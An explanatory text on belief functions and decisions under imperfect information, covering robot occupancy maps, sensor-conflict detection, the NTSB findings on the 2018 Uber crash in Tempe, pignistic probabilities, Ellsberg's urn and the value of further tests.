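*How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* points out that the conflict mass tends towards 1 as an agent combines more reports, so a high value may only mean that there were many reports. If ten sensors each put 0.9 on "occupied" and 0.1 on "free", the conflict mass is already 0.65. An agent should therefore compare the conflict mass with the value expected from that many sources in good agreement, not with a fixed limit.

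### One cell in a robot's map

Mobile robots build their maps from thousands of sensor readings. One kind of map, an occupancy grid, divides the floor into small square cells and stores the probability that each one contains an obstacle. If the robot stores only this probability, a value of 0.5 can mean either that no sensor has observed the cell or that the evidence for and against an obstacle is equally strong. The robot needs to observe the cell in the first case, but may need to check its sensors in the second.

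Masses distinguish an unseen cell from one with conflicting readings. An unseen cell has all its mass on "occupied or free". A cell with conflicting readings might have one that puts a mass of 0.6 on "occupied" and another that puts 0.6 on "free", each leaving the remaining 0.4 on "occupied or free".

| | Unseen cell | Cell with opposing readings | The same cell after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
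| Occupied | 0 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Free | 0 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Occupied or free | 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Conflict | 0 | 0.36 | Removed |

*Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025) gives the normalised update for a single cell as one formula. If the cell has masses o on "occupied" and f on "free", and a new reading puts s on "occupied", then

new mass on "occupied" = [o + s(1 − o − f)] / (1 − s × f).

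Here o is 0 and both f and s are 0.6, so the result is 0.24/0.64 = 0.375. After normalising, the cell still differs from an unseen one because only 0.25 of its mass is uncommitted.

A Bayesian can reply, as with the coin of unknown bias, that the robot should also count the readings for and against an obstacle. An unseen cell has counts of 0 and 0, while a disputed cell might have 5 and 5. With a uniform prior, both cells have an estimated 0.5 probability of containing an obstacle, but the variance is 0.083 for the unseen cell and 0.019 for the disputed one.

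Current robots use this approach. In *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (2026), the map stores a Beta distribution, the mathematical form of such a pair of counts, for each claim about each map element. *Efficient Manipulation-Enhanced Semantic Mapping With Uncertainty-Informed Action Selection* (2025) and *MS-MEM* (2026) store similar distributions for cluttered scenes, where some objects hide others. They extend the distributions to more than two answers so that the map can also record what kind of object is present.

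The Bayesian reply works for this example. Belief functions are not the only way to distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence.

### Do belief functions make better maps?

In *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) point out a flaw in earlier comparisons that found belief functions gave better maps than probabilities. The earlier researchers had chosen the strength of a single reading separately for each method, so one method could win simply because its readings counted for more.

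In Berlenko and Krinkin's first experiment, with three simulated robots, Dempster's rule produced obstacle boundaries 12% sharper than the Bayesian method did. They then matched the readings used by the two methods. If a laser hit raised the probability of an obstacle from 0.5 to 0.88, they gave the belief-function map a mass of 0.76 on "occupied" and 0.24 on "occupied or empty", because 0.76 plus half of 0.24 is also 0.88. With matched readings, the boundaries from Dempster's rule were 22% less sharp.

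The Bayesian method did best on every measure in all 15 runs of each simulation, though often by very little. With one robot, it classified 99.25% of cells correctly, compared with 99.12% for Dempster's rule. On laser data from two real buildings, it led by about 1.8 and 0.7 percentage points. Yager's rule did worse than Dempster's at drawing boundaries because every disagreement made a cell more uncertain. In a test of 500 routes planned from the maps, both methods succeeded 99.8% of the time.

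This is good evidence that belief functions do not give better probabilities, but the result depends partly on how one matches the readings. In the single-robot simulation, when Berlenko and Krinkin matched them by plausibility instead, Dempster's rule did slightly better on boundaries and on the average squared error of the probabilities. They also scored only the final probability for each cell, so the experiment did not test whether a robot can make good use of the extra information. A Bayesian map with counts likewise scored exactly the same as one without them.

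The conflict mass can help detect movement. If a cell has long been free and a new reading shows it occupied, the conflict mass between the old map and the new reading is high, and a likely explanation is that something moved there. Berlenko and Krinkin prove that every informative reading lowers the uncommitted mass, whether or not it agrees with earlier readings, so the uncommitted mass would not reveal the movement. A Bayesian program could also look for movement by flagging readings to which it had assigned a low probability.

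### A badly aligned sensor

Conflict can also reveal a faulty sensor. In *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning*, Schumann, Wodtko and colleagues (2024) simulated a car with two lidars (laser distance sensors), one of which was turned 5° from its correct position. The two lidars therefore placed the same parked cars and lamp posts in different spots, and many map cells were occupied according to one lidar and free according to the other.

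Some common ways of combining probabilities hide disagreement between sensors. One takes the higher of the two probabilities, and another calculates 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If the car's two lidars give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that a cell is occupied, the second formula gives 0.91, so the car treats the cell as an obstacle and keeps no record of the disagreement. Multiplying the odds, as standard Bayesian maps do, gives 0.5, the same as for an unseen cell.

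Schumann and colleagues instead store belief, disbelief and uncertainty for each cell, and classify it as unknown, free, occupied or in conflict. A cell is unknown if its uncertainty is high, and in conflict if the evidence is strong but divided. The car then calculates what share of the apparent obstacles nearby are really conflicts, giving more weight to closer cells. If the share is too high, the car alerts the driver or a supervisor, and either stops or continues cautiously.

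The car can drive towards conflicting cells at first, because getting closer may resolve the conflict. An angular error of 5° shifts an object's measured position by about 1.7 metres at 20 metres, but by only 0.4 metres at 5 metres. The planner can therefore choose a route towards such cells, with an added penalty, but must not drive over them. If the cells are still in conflict when the car gets close, it treats them as occupied. This rule also handles a lidar mounted slightly too far to one side, whose error does not shrink as the car approaches.

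This is an advantage over Bayesian maps that store one probability per cell, though Schumann and colleagues present it as an advantage over Bayesian maps in general. Their three numbers can be translated into a Beta distribution, so a Bayesian map that stores counts could support the same four classes.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded.

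| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
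| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, and the system tracked her until the crash. But whenever the system changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. An object newly classified as "other" had no history and no assumed destination, so the system predicted that it would not move. If the system had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build a short history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like other traffic.

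The successive labels contradicted one another only about what kind of object she was. Her positions would still have shown something crossing the road. Because the system tied the positions to the label, it discarded information that was not in dispute, just as storing the fact that John has children in the same entry as a disputed age would lose that fact. The system could have kept "vehicle, bicycle or something else" as an imprecise classification and continued to use the whole track.

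The frame of possible answers was also too narrow. The NTSB found that the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Combining the labels better would not have added the missing answer.

These faults alone do not explain the crash. When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. Uber's system had also switched off the car's own emergency braking. In simulations by the manufacturer, Volvo, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

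The NTSB found that the crash's probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to keep them from growing complacent, and it attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors it cited were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona didn't oversee testing sufficiently.

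Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the same events, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Because Uber made these changes together, the simulation cannot show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped on its own.

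## Deciding what to do and what to find out next

Agents often have to act on imperfect information. For example, a car whose sensors disagree has to brake or drive on before anyone knows which sensor is wrong. Agents also have to judge whether to find out more before acting, and which inquiry would help.

### Holding beliefs and placing bets

Smets separates two levels. At the credal level (from the Latin *credo*, "I believe"), the agent holds its beliefs as masses on sets of answers. At the pignistic level (from *pignus*, a bet), it turns those masses into probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities). Smets accepts the Bayesian argument that coherent decisions require probabilities, but he does not accept that an agent needs them when it has nothing to decide.

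Smets (2013), in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, derives the rule for moving from one level to the other. The agent divides each mass equally among the answers in its set, so the pignistic probability of an answer x is

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A|, over all sets A that contain x.

For the three soldiers, each of whom contributes a mass of 1/3 to the posts he might occupy, this gives:

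| Source of the mass | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier 3, always at P1 | 6/18 | 0 | 0 |
| Soldier 1, at P1 or P2 | 3/18 | 3/18 | 0 |
| Soldier 2, at any post | 2/18 | 2/18 | 2/18 |
| Pignistic probability | 11/18 | 5/18 | 2/18 |

An attacker who wants to avoid the guard should therefore go through P3.

If new information arrives before the decision, Smets updates the masses first and then converts them to probabilities. Once the agent sees that P2 is empty, the masses are 2/3 on P1 and 1/3 on "P1 or P3", so the pignistic probability of P1 is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with the Bayesian's 0.85. The gap is small, but it shows that Smets's agent doesn't behave like a Bayesian who started from the probabilities in the table.

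### Why equal shares?

Smets's derivation rests mainly on a requirement about averaging. Suppose a witness accuses Ann, one of two suspects, and there is a 40% chance that the witness saw the crime and a 60% chance that they are only guessing. If they saw it, Ann is guilty, but if they are guessing, the agent has no evidence and would bet on Ann at 1/2. Averaging the two cases gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.7. Smets requires the agent to get the same number by converting its combined masses, which are 0.4 on Ann and 0.6 on both suspects. Equal sharing does this, and it is the only rule that always does, given some milder conditions, such as that the names of the answers make no difference.

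Dezert and Smarandache (2008), in *A new probabilistic transformation of belief mass assignment*, prefer to divide a shared mass mostly in proportion to the masses already assigned to the single answers. This gives more decisive probabilities, which they consider useful in automated systems such as target trackers. But in the example, their rule gives a probability of 0.9985 that Ann is guilty. An agent that followed it would pay almost $1 for a ticket worth $1 if Ann is guilty, even though it saw a 60% chance of learning that the witness saw nothing, after which it would value the ticket at 50 cents.

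According to *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013), any conversion other than equal sharing would make the agent's betting irrational. Smets (2005) argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must also accept the averaging requirement. Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, find this argument technical and not very compelling. The witness example is a good argument for averaging, but it rests on the assumption that an agent with no evidence should bet at 1/2, which is the principle of insufficient reason again.

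### How finely to divide the answers

The rule therefore depends on the frame, as that principle does. Suppose P3 consists of two huts and the attacker counts each as a separate answer. Soldier 2's mass now covers four answers, and the probabilities change from 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 to 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. With five huts, P3 gets 0.24 and P2 gets 0.21, so the attacker should go through P2 instead, although nobody has learned anything new about the guard.

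Smets replies that the agent must choose a betting frame before it converts its masses. This seems easy for the attacker, who is choosing between posts, so the huts make no difference. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, objects that it is not always clear how to choose the frame, and that users of the rule often overlook the question.

The natural policy of distinguishing only the answers that affect the bet on offer can lead to a sure loss. If someone offers the attacker a ticket on P1, the relevant answers are "P1" and "not P1", and the pignistic probability of P1 is 2/3. The same policy gives 1/3 for a ticket on P2 and 1/6 for one on P3. An attacker who bought all three tickets at these prices would pay 7/6 of a dollar for a certain return of one dollar. Smets's reply therefore works only if the agent keeps the same frame for all the bets it might combine.

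Denœux also describes a result by Nic Wilson about an agent that considers every possible way of subdividing its frame. The expected values it can get range from the one found by assuming the worst answer within each set to the one found by assuming the best. For example, the pignistic probability of P3 can be anywhere between its belief, 0, and its plausibility, 1/3. An agent with no reason to prefer a particular frame is left with this whole range.

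### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised two choices that show how people treat such ranges. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. People first choose between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. They then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

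Denœux and Shenoy report that people often prefer betting on red to betting on black, yet also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If people just want the best chance of winning, no single probability function fits both preferences. The first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets.

The information about the urn assigns a mass of 1/3 to red and 2/3 to "black or yellow". Splitting the 2/3 equally between black and yellow gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so Smets's agent is indifferent in both choices. An alternative is to rank bets by their lower expected value, which is the sum of each mass times the worst payoff in its set. The upper expected value uses the best payoff.

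| $100 if the ball is | Pignistic expected value | Lower expected value | Upper expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| Black | $33 | $0 | $67 |
| Red or yellow | $67 | $33 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $67 | $67 | $67 |

Ranking by the lower value reproduces the common pattern, and ranking by the upper value reverses it. The agent can also rank by a weighted average of the two, with weight α, called the pessimism index, on the lower value and 1 − α on the upper. Any α above 1/2 produces the common pattern.

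However, complete pessimism does not describe people well. In another of Ellsberg's examples, one urn contains 1,000 balls numbered from 1 to 1,000, and a second contains 1,000 balls with those numbers in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 for drawing a particular number, such as 687. Many people choose the second urn, although its expected value could be as low as $0, while the first urn's is 10 cents. A pessimism index of 0.8 fits both this choice and the common pattern, but it values the second urn at $20, which is far too much for a bet on one number in a thousand.

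Denœux and Shenoy also describe informal experiments with an urn of n balls, exactly one of them red and the rest in any mix of five other colours. Players chose a colour and won if a ball of that colour was drawn. Everyone chose red when n was seven or less, and several people switched to another colour when n was eight or more. If the other five colours were equally likely, each would already have a better chance than red at n = 7, with a probability of 6/35 compared with 1/7. People therefore seem to dislike unknown chances, but they give up a known chance when it is small enough.

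### Is the common pattern rational?

Bayesians often argue for single probabilities by showing that an agent without them can be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent values tickets on Ellsberg's urn at their lower expected values, which are $33 for red and nothing for black or yellow. If it has to sell at these prices, an opponent can buy all three tickets for $33 and collect $100 whichever color is drawn.

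Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that an agent can buy and sell at different prices. This agent would pay nothing for a ticket on black, but would not sell one for less than $67. Selling all three tickets would then bring in $167, more than the $100 it would have to pay out. The sure-loss argument works only against an agent that has to take either side of a bet at one price. Smets thinks the argument justifies using probabilities for decisions, since agents are sometimes forced to bet. But a doctor choosing a treatment is not forced to take both sides of a bet. According to Denœux, Paul Snow has also questioned whether Smets's own model avoids sure losses, and Smets's rebuttal remained unpublished.

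The statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle" provides a stronger argument for single probabilities. If the ball is yellow, both bets in Ellsberg's first choice pay nothing and both bets in the second pay $100. By this principle, yellow should therefore make no difference, and someone who prefers red in the first choice should prefer "red or yellow" in the second. The best reply is that yellow does affect how much the agent knows about the chances of winning. Nobody knows how many balls are black, but exactly 60 are black or yellow, which explains why betting on "black or yellow" feels safer. This justifies the preference only if an agent may reasonably pay to avoid an unknown chance.

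Avoiding unknown chances can also mean missing a guaranteed gain. Suppose an urn contains only black and yellow balls, in an unknown mix. One bet wins $15 on black and loses $10 on yellow, and another wins $15 on yellow and loses $10 on black. Each bet's lowest possible expected value is −$10, so a cautious agent that considers them one at a time refuses both, although together they guarantee a profit of $5. An agent that assigned black any single probability would accept at least one. The cautious agent can avoid the mistake by evaluating both bets together, but only if it knows the second is coming.

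These arguments show that the common pattern has a drawback, not that it is irrational. The drawback seems acceptable when whoever filled the urn profits from the agent's losses. It is harder to justify when an agent makes thousands of small decisions with no opponent, because the opportunities the agent refuses will add up.

Other rules fall between these extremes. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) propose shrinking the set of probabilities towards its centre, by an amount that depends on how much the agent dislikes imprecision, and then using the worst case. For black in Ellsberg's urn, shrinking the range of 0 to 2/3 by half gives 1/6 to 1/2, so the bet is worth $17 instead of $0. Another rule, maximality, rejects an action only if some other action does better on every compatible probability function. It permits betting on either red or black, so it allows the common pattern without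 recommending it.

The choice of rule often matters less once the agent has some evidence. In an example from Denœux, an investor compares stocks under three economic scenarios. With no information about the scenarios, five standard rules lead to four different choices. After the investor assigns masses to the scenarios, ranking the stocks by lower, upper or pignistic expected value puts the same one first, although maximality still leaves two to choose from.

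### What an inquiry is worth

Instead of choosing a rule for acting under imperfect information, an agent can try to improve the information. Xu, Hsia and Smets (2013), in *A Belief-Function Based Decision Support System*, describe a program that calculates whether this is worthwhile. For a test with a positive or negative result,

value of the test = BetP(positive) × value of the best action after a positive result + BetP(negative) × value of the best action after a negative result − cost of the test.

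The program compares this with the value of the best action without a test. Suppose the attacker loses 18 points if they meet the guard. Going through P3 straight away has an expected loss of 18 × 2/18 = 2 points. An attacker who looks at P2 first can go through it if it is empty and use another post if it is not, and so avoids the guard either way. Looking is therefore worth up to 2 points.

Xu and colleagues apply the method to radioactive waste leaking into a river from one of seven known dumps or from an unknown one. Each test costs $1,000 to $7,000, digging costs $10,000 to $60,000, and leaving the leak could cost up to $400,000. The program recommends starting with a $1,000 test at one point on the river. If the result is positive, the leak is probably farther upstream than the known dumps, so nobody should dig at any of them. If the result is negative, the next test should be at the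 dump where delay would be most expensive. The program looks only one test ahead, so it can miss a pair of tests that are informative only together.

### Matching the inquiry to the imperfection

The calculation compares only the tests that somebody has thought of. Smets ended his 1999 chapter by asking how an agent with several sensors can recognise which kind of ignorance it faces, and added that there had been almost no work on combining the different kinds. The distinctions between the four kinds at least suggest where to look for further tests.

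| Imperfection | What reduces it | What usually wastes effort |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecision | A finer instrument, or a coarser question | Asking how sure the source is |
| Uncertainty from ignorance | More evidence about the answer or the source | More decimal places from the same source |
| Vagueness | An agreed definition | More measurements |
| Inconsistency | Checking the sources, their dates and their definitions | Averaging the reports without checking them |

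If uncertainty comes from irreducible chance, further inquiry won't reduce it, and the agent can only limit possible losses, for example by betting less or buying insurance.

The easiest remedy is often to ask a coarser question. If a water bath has to be between 15 and 30 °C, a thermometer that shows 21 in whole degrees is good enough. The agent should therefore begin by asking whether the answers that are still possible would lead to different actions. If they would not, it can act without gathering more information.

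If they would, it makes sense to check definitions next, because the results of every other inquiry depend on them. Fixing one problem can also expose another. For example, two thermometers that read in whole degrees may both show 21, while replacing them with finer ones in the same water gives 20.7 and 21.3, which reduces the imprecision but reveals an inconsistency.

### A dispute about a cold office

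Suppose a lease requires an office to be at least 20 °C during working hours. The landlord takes ten readings in the middle of the room and gets an average of 20.4 °C. The tenant takes ten near the door and gets an average of 18.5 °C. Each average has a standard uncertainty of 0.065 °C, as in the water bath example, so the difference of 1.9 °C is about 20 times its own standard uncertainty.

If they mistake this for random measurement error, they will repeat the measurements. Ninety more readings at each spot would reduce the uncertainty from scatter, but both averages would stay roughly where they are. Each side would become more confident in its own figure, and the dispute would continue. By the formula for valuing a test, the extra readings have negative value, because they take time and no likely result would change what either side should do.

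A better first step is to put the two thermometers side by side. If their readings still differ by 1.9 °C, at least one is faulty, and the remedy is to have both calibrated. If they agree, both original averages were probably right and the two places differ in temperature. The lease does not specify whether the draughty space by the door counts as part of the office, and more temperature readings can't resolve that.

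The landlord and tenant then need to agree on a definition. Suppose they measure at two more spots and find 20.3 and 20.2 °C. The average of all four spots is 19.85 °C, give or take about 0.11 °C, which is too cold. Without the spot by the door, the average is 20.3 °C, which is warm enough. Since the definition decides the outcome, they should base it on the purpose of the rule, for example by measuring where people have desks. Ideally, they would have written the definition into the lease before measuring.
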